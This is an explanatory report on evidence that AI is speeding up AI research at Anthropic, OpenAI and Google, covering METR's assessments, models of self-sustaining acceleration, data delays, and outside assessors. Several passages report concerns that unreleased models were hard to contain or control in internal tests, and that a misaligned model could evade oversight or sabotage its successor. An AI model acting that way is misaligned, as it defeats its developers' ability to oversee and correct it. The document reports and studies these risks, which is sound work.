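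By Amdahl's law, the work left to humans increasingly limits the pace of research as AI takes over the rest. Anthropic has already found that engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it, and that its staff have more new ideas than they can pursue. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, while major new ideas come years apart. That is a good reason to expect some acceleration even if AI lacks excellent judgment, but it doesn't show how much.

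### METR's trials with software developers

Controlled trials are a better test than asking people how much AI helps them, because people can be wrong even about whether it helps at all. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

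METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools and more developers to better assess how much AI is accelerating AI research, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers who returned from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those are likely to be the tasks AI helps with most. This problem will get worse as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it.

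An 18% saving in time is a speedup of 1.2x, far below the 4x that Anthropic's employees reported a month later. Both results could be right, since Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and were doing different work. But the trials are a good reason not to take the 4x literally.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, rather than timing individual workers. It then considered how much of the change was due to AI.

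The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR calling the access "unprecedented" and notes that it included the company's forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

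METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |
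| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making nearly two years' worth of its previous progress in one year. The top public scores on Epoch's index showed no such acceleration. Mowshowitz explains that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with little other change in pace, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

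METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is a measurement error. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its models, and METR is unsure how well the results apply to broader real-world work.

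METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. If the true acceleration were only 1.3x, AI would account for about 0.24. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

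Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that the public can partly check the 1.9x figure and has to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

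Readers have some reason to trust METR. It disclosed the redactions, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies. But METR accepts free use of their models, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Even without the redactions, the evidence would have left some questions open, since METR notes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

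### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.)

AI improves because companies use more training compute and find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the contribution from compute stays the same, algorithmic progress would have to triple, from one unit to three, to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

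Finding better algorithms takes researchers and computing power for their experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With computing power held fixed, doubling progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra guesses that the speedup needed by now is about 10x. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about 12x.

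That agreement provides limited reassurance, because METR's developer trials called staff estimates like these into question. The calculation also works in reverse, so anyone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers are working ten times faster has reason to think that progress has less than doubled, or that something other than AI caused much of the acceleration.

Computing power for experiments is the obvious candidate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

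software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If R&D compute stays the same, labor has to grow 3.5 times to double software progress. But if R&D compute also doubles, labor only has to double, and the extra labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives, so a direct measurement could overturn the result. There is also a question of how to assign credit. If the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for some of that growth too. But a company that ran short of chips would lose this part of the acceleration however good its AI was. (Whether the speedup can feed on itself depends on more than its present size.)

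### Disclosures from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reports similar changes but gives less basis for estimating their overall effect. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company warned that overall progress probably would not rise as quickly as these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set its research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

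*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. By Amdahl's law, even useful work speeds up a project only if it removes a delay, so research was not necessarily going four times as fast.

A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November. It includes OpenAI's own version of the ECI and covers several of the quantities that Chan and colleagues want companies to track, such as how researchers divide their time and how agent use compares with the cost of human labor. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep publishing such series with the same definitions, outsiders will be able to see whether models improve faster as agents do more of the work.

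Google's best-known figure is the share of its new code that AI generates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) puts it at 75%, with engineers approving the code. Chan and colleagues had cited 50% in March. The figure covers code throughout Google, including products that have little to do with AI research, so it is weak evidence about how quickly Google is improving its models.

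Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also measures who leads the work. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. This measure is closer to *f* in Amdahl's law than the share of code is, but it does not show how much time Claude saves.

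### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have written this kind of acceleration into their safety policies, though they define it differently.

| Company and policy | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
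| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has helped make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

Anthropic's threshold is the easiest to compare with METR's results, and the two are very close. In its public August report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have passed 2 already. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators pointed to a speedup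 of 1.97x.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

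An estimate of 1.9x, with an interval from 1.5x to 2.8x, is consistent with either side of this disagreement. The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average rate over an earlier period, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 25% higher than METR's baseline, a 2x acceleration by METR's measure would be only 1.6x by Anthropic's. A company could avoid some of this ambiguity by deciding in advance to act once it can no longer rule out having crossed the threshold.

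In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed levels at which the more detailed metrics it publishes would trigger limits. The share of research that Claude leads could therefore rise from 26% to 60% without requiring Anthropic to act, unless the company also judged that overall progress had doubled. Choosing such levels is hard because a lab could have AI lead most of its work and still make ordinary progress. Bodkin and colleagues instead propose that independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI, and that work on it stop if they can't.

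## What measurements would show that the acceleration sustains itself?

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, even if a company adds no people or computing power. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before does not show this, because a one-time jump to a faster but constant pace would produce the same estimate.

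Cotra points out that AI's uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

Full automation of research would not guarantee acceleration either. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why it need not. Suppose AI does all the research and each new model gets 10% more of it done per month than the last, but each improvement takes 20% more work than the one before. Each new model then takes about 9% longer to develop than its predecessor.

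### Three links in a loop

Cunningham and eight other economists describe a loop in which better models add to research effort, which produces more efficient algorithms, which in turn produce better models. They measure algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. If a company can train an equally good model with half the computing power, its efficiency has doubled.

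The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in a result when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1.

| Link | How to measure it | Rough value |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to efficiency | Growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by growth of research effort | 1 (both triple each year) |
| Efficiency to capability | Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold | 6.5 |
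| Capability to research effort | Extra research effort from one more ECI point | Uncertain; perhaps 9% |

With these values, the product is 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or about 0.6. It would reach 1 if each extra ECI point added about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

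Small differences around this threshold have large long-run effects. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the previous one, that the numbers of people and chips stay fixed, and that doubling research effort halves the time a project takes. Suppose also that the first doubling takes eight months, roughly the historical pace, and that each doubling adds 4.5 points to the ECI. Those points multiply research effort by 2.2 in an example above the threshold (a product of 1.14) and by 1.8 in an example below it (a product of 0.85).

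| Doubling | Research needed | Effort, above | Months, above | Effort, below | Months, below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 16 | 23.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 32 | 51.5 | 5.0 | 18.9 | 13.5 |

In the case below the threshold, progress slows down even though AI makes research effort 19 times as large. After two doublings the two cases are less than two months apart, but six doublings take a little over three years in the faster case and more than five in the slower one. If nothing else changed, the faster case would fit infinitely many doublings into 88 months, which meets Cunningham and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion. In practice some limit would prevent this. Real companies also keep adding people and chips, so progress could speed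 up for a while even in the slower case.

### How firm is the 9% estimate?

The 9% figure comes from a simple comparison of two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x uplift, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points.

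This estimate could easily be too high. The staff probably overestimated their uplift, and research effort includes computing power for experiments as well as their labor. And the survey was about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent points may add more than early ones did. If uplift rose from 4x to the 12x that Anthropic's staff have informally reported, and research effort rose with it, the return would exceed 15% per point as long as the models gained less than about seven points in the meantime.

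The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 study of the first stage of training. They also cite a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that efficiency across all stages grows tenfold each year. If only that number changes, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the loop is already self-sustaining. The threshold would rise again if research effort has also been growing faster than they assume. That is plausible, given that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

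The calculation is therefore more useful as a guide to what to measure than as evidence that the loop is still weak. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

The condition also leaves out money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could tip the system into acceleration even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone. The economic loop would probably work more slowly than the research loop, because companies have to build data centers first.

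### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by a different route. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev's version describes whether one improvement in AI leads to larger or smaller improvements in later models:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

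Here *a* is how much a small gain in capability would raise research productivity without bottlenecks, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model, and *σ* is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose a small gain would make research 4% more productive, but people can review and use only 30% of what AI produces, so the benefit is 1.2%. If the next gain is 1% harder to achieve, *R* is 1.2/1 = 1.2 and improvements amplify one another. If reviewers fall behind and people can use only 20%, *R* drops to 0.8, even though the AI is as capable as before.

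Unlike the economists' basic condition, Burtsev's model includes the delay before a better AI model speeds up the work on its successor. Because of this delay, a company can cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. The effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* per development cycle, however much research the company does. If a cycle takes six months, the effect could double every six months when *R* is 2, but would take at least 3.6 years to double when *R* is 1.1. Noisy test scores could hide such a gradual change for a long time.

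Progress can also be fast when *R* is below 1. A company that hires more researchers or buys more chips progresses faster, but in Burtsev's basic model this does not change *R*. The slope of a capability chart is therefore a poor guide to whether progress sustains itself.

Crossing the threshold doesn't have to lead to runaway growth either. Burtsev simulated a research field with a fixed limit, in which progress gets harder as AI approaches that limit. The parameters are illustrative, and the years below are not forecasts.

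| Highest value of *R* | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback that never comes near the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third row, *R* rises just above 1 and falls below it well before AGI, but that short period has a lasting effect. A new research method could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

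Measurements at a single company could also fail to show that *R* has crossed the threshold. Suppose two labs each have an *R* of 0.8 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's published work, software and former employees. Neither lab would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an *R* of 1.1.

### Which links look stronger now?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered each link in the loop separately. Davidson took METR's assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

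| Link | Davidson's change of view | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to research labor | Much stronger | How much of the speedup AI caused |
| Labor to total research effort | Stronger | Whether computing power becomes a bottleneck later |
| Research effort to capability | A little stronger | Whether easy gains from new training methods continue |

The change in the first row is the best supported, since moderate gains in capability seem to have greatly increased the amount of research labor available. The change in the second row is less certain. Davidson reasons that progress doubled because labor grew while computing power kept growing at the same rate, which rules out the view that extra labor is nearly useless without extra chips. But if Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments grew too, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labor can do alone.

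Someone who doubts that AI caused the speedup still has to explain it. If research became more productive for some other reason, the link from effort to capability is stronger than it seemed, although one successful training method does not show that research will stay so productive. Davidson also expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

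### Possible bottlenecks

**Computing power for experiments.** Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. How much this matters depends on whether better ideas can make up for fewer experiments. In the formula Tadepalli uses, ten times as much labor with the same computing power produces about 3.5 times as much progress. If each idea needed a fixed amount of testing and every chip were already busy, ten times as much labor would produce no extra progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

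According to Lorica's summary, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is the best evidence against this bottleneck, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic can also buy more chips, so the finding doesn't show that acceleration would continue without additional chips, as it must to be self-sustaining.

**A shortage of good ideas.** METR tested how much AI agents gain from larger budgets in a contest to train a small language model faster. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This is direct evidence that agents can run out of easy ideas and stall, although the agents' results come from a single run and newer models may do better.

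The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress attributed to algorithms comes from better data. Companies can filter their existing data well only once, and expert-written material is expensive. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make data less of a constraint. AI could also help produce new training exercises, most easily where a computer can check the answers, so a data shortage might mainly slow progress on work that computers can't easily check.

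**Ideas that work only at large scale.** Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is computing power for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, has no effect until the company builds a larger computer, so even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for that construction.

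Companies may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger computers every year. If their computing power stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

If AI speeds up only some parts of AI research, the remaining parts limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law), and the result would be a growth spurt rather than lasting acceleration. AI could also keep getting better at optimizing algorithms while improving slowly at work that is harder to check, in which case acceleration inside the labs would affect the economy much less.

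### Did AI cause the speedup?

The best-known alternative explanation is a new training method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup could be a delayed result of using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

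This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that reasoning models drove the earlier acceleration. It could also explain why public data show no second acceleration at OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily. But similar changes in pace can have different causes, and METR saw internal evidence that it thought pointed to AI as the cause.

More computing power could also explain the acceleration, whether it was used for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, or for training. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the model's jump in capability may have come from an unusually large training run, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. METR concluded that training compute did not drive the overall acceleration, but it could still have given one model a temporary boost.

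Future data should help to show whether the acceleration comes from a new training method or from AI's own contribution. A new training method would probably change the pace once, followed by a steady trend, as happened at OpenAI after 2024. If AI's own contribution is driving progress, the pace should rise again as the models improve, without a matching increase in computing power. Companies could also test this directly by having some teams work with an older model.

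### What economists want companies to disclose

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and publish without giving away their methods.

| Unknown | Useful data |
|---|---|
| How fast algorithms improve | Training compute for models released since 2024, and efficiency gains at several model sizes |
| How fast research effort grows | Spending on researchers, experiments and AI agents, with an index of their prices |
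| How much better models add to research | Controlled trials, agents' results on real training problems, and the share of technical advances AI produces |
| Whether labor can replace computing power | Managers' estimates of progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both |

Some of these data are starting to appear. In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Neither measurement shows how much an improvement in AI raises research output, which is the least certain number in the feedback loop.

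AI companies could test this by running a trial each time they release a new model. Suppose the new model scores four ECI points higher than the old one, and a company randomly assigns one of the two to each research team and gives every team the same computing power. On the economists' main estimates, teams with the new model would have to get about 85% more research done than the other teams to meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. One result that high could be a temporary speed-up, but several in a row, at companies whose computing power was growing no faster than before, would be strong evidence that AI progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration.

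## Could a break begin before public data show it?

A company that ran such trials could learn of a self-sustaining acceleration long before anyone else. Statistical agencies need time to collect data and correct their first estimates, and AI companies can use their best models for months before outsiders can test them.

### How long official figures take

| American figure | First estimate | Revisions | Typical size of revision |
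|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (annual rate) | About a month after the quarter ends | One and two months later, then each September | About 0.6 points by the third estimate, 1.2 points in the long run |
| Productivity growth (annual rate) | About five weeks after the quarter ends | About a month later, then as data on output and hours change | 1.3 points in the latest case |
| Payroll employment | Usually the first Friday of the next month | In each of the next two months, then yearly against tax records | About 50,000 jobs at first; about 0.2% of all jobs in the yearly revision |

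Political trouble can add to these delays. A government shutdown held up the first estimate of GDP for the third quarter of 2025 until December 23, almost two months late.

First estimates of economic growth are least reliable when the economy changes abruptly, because statisticians fill gaps in the data by assuming that recent trends continued. In January 2009, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that American output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later it revised the figure to 6.2%, and it now puts the decline at about 8.5%, the worst quarter in half a century. If AI caused a sudden boom, first estimates could similarly understate growth.

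Statisticians can also revise past growth figures by changing what they count. Until 1999, American GDP left out most of the software that businesses bought, and counting it as investment raised measured growth for earlier years. Statisticians could one day make the same change for the uncounted investment behind the productivity J-curve.

Suppose productivity growth jumps on January 1. The first quarterly figure appears in early May, but one good quarter would be weak evidence. The second appears in early August and is revised in early September, and the yearly GDP revision follows at the end of that month. Even a large and obvious jump could therefore take about nine months to confirm. A capability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of about 5.7 during the nine-month delay.

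| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

A time horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 153 hours, or nearly four working weeks, in nine months. METR can test public models soon after their release, so nobody has to wait for GDP figures to learn this. But economic data would always reflect much weaker models than the ones already in use, and a smaller rise in productivity growth would take years to confirm.

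### Faster sources

| Source | How often new data arrive | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll companies' records | Weekly or monthly | The self-employed, employers that use other payroll companies, and the reasons for a change |
| AI companies' usage logs | Continuously, though companies publish only summaries | Rivals' products, and whether anyone used the results |
| Electricity demand | Hourly for regional grids | What the computers are doing, and data centers that generate their own power |
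| Chip sales | Monthly from the manufacturer TSMC, quarterly from Nvidia | When buyers install the chips and what they use them for |

Payroll records and usage logs would be most informative together. A fall in hiring would be more likely to be caused by AI if it occurred in occupations where people had just started handing whole tasks to AI. Researchers can't easily make this comparison across the economy because AI companies publish usage data in different categories and at different times.

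Electricity and chip data are hard for companies to hide but also hard to interpret. Suppose a data center uses 100 megawatts to answer customers' questions, and its owner switches half the chips to running AI systems that do research. The electricity meter still reads 100 megawatts. Physical data would reveal a construction boom, but they might not reveal a change in how companies use the computers they already have.

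### Models that outsiders cannot test

An AI company can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model, while customers use an older one. Kinniment and colleagues test the capabilities of public models, so their trend doesn't include unreleased ones.

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees doubt that the companies can release them safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

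These sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model produced many of the year's other mathematical results. These results are good evidence of a large gap between unreleased and public models in mathematics, but they do not show how large the gap is in other work.

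Gaps between internal use and release have lasted months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Anthropic's research staff were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, and selected organizations received it in April. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9, at least ten weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview.

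A constant delay between internal development and release would only postpone the evidence of an acceleration, but a growing delay could hide it. Suppose a company's internal models double their time horizon every 3.6 months, but the wait before release grows from three months to nine over the course of a year. Released models would advance by only six months of internal progress that year, so their time horizon would double every 7.2 months. If the internal doubling time had just fallen from 7.2 months to 3.6, public data would show no change.

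Safety concerns could lengthen the wait before a model's release. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. But Anthropic added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could act against its developer or sabotage its successor long before release. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before its public release.

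### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large AI developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade their control. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others, but not when it only uses the model internally.

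New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's approach. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

These laws should make it harder for a company to conceal a serious accident, and California also protects whistleblowers. But they address catastrophic risk and do not require companies to publish the time horizons of their best internal models or how much AI has sped up their research. A company could comply fully while its research accelerated, and the public might learn only that the company had a procedure for assessing the danger.

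Voluntary company reports can also understate an acceleration. Chan and Huamani report that METR, after seeing Anthropic's private data, concluded that the company's public August risk report understated how much its progress had accelerated.

### Outside assessors

In early 2026, METR tried assessing AI without relying on public releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone has released a new model. The companies decided which non-public information METR could publish.

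In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

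Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of information too sensitive to publish. Outsiders need those details to judge whether AI or additional chips caused an acceleration. The redactions in METR's autumn assessment showed that METR can warn the public of a change without being able to give enough evidence for others to check the warning.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower.

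| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, including during internal use | Six staff for four months; restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
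| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which outside assessors can see more than they can publish. Transluce's staff will be able to study at least one internal-only model, including its unedited reasoning, but may publish only about released models. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them. Transluce may say publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list the access requests that OpenAI declined.

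Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

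Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But by December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

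Broader access for outside assessors would not necessarily reveal a break either. OpenAI's first assessments cover whether its models behave safely and whether its safeguards work, and none of the four organizations involved is assigned to measure the pace of OpenAI's research. METR's work at Anthropic is the only recent outside assessment to examine research pace in depth. Another company could double its pace without any assessor looking for the change.

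### Could a large transition stay hidden?

Secrecy probably could not last, because a transition that changed the world would need chips, electricity and customers, all of which leave traces. Data centers take years to build and are visible from the air. Chipmakers report their sales, and publicly traded companies have to disclose large contracts and changes in revenue. People also talk, as more than two dozen did to Axios. Companies want credit for their successes, which is why the world learned of the mathematical proofs within weeks.

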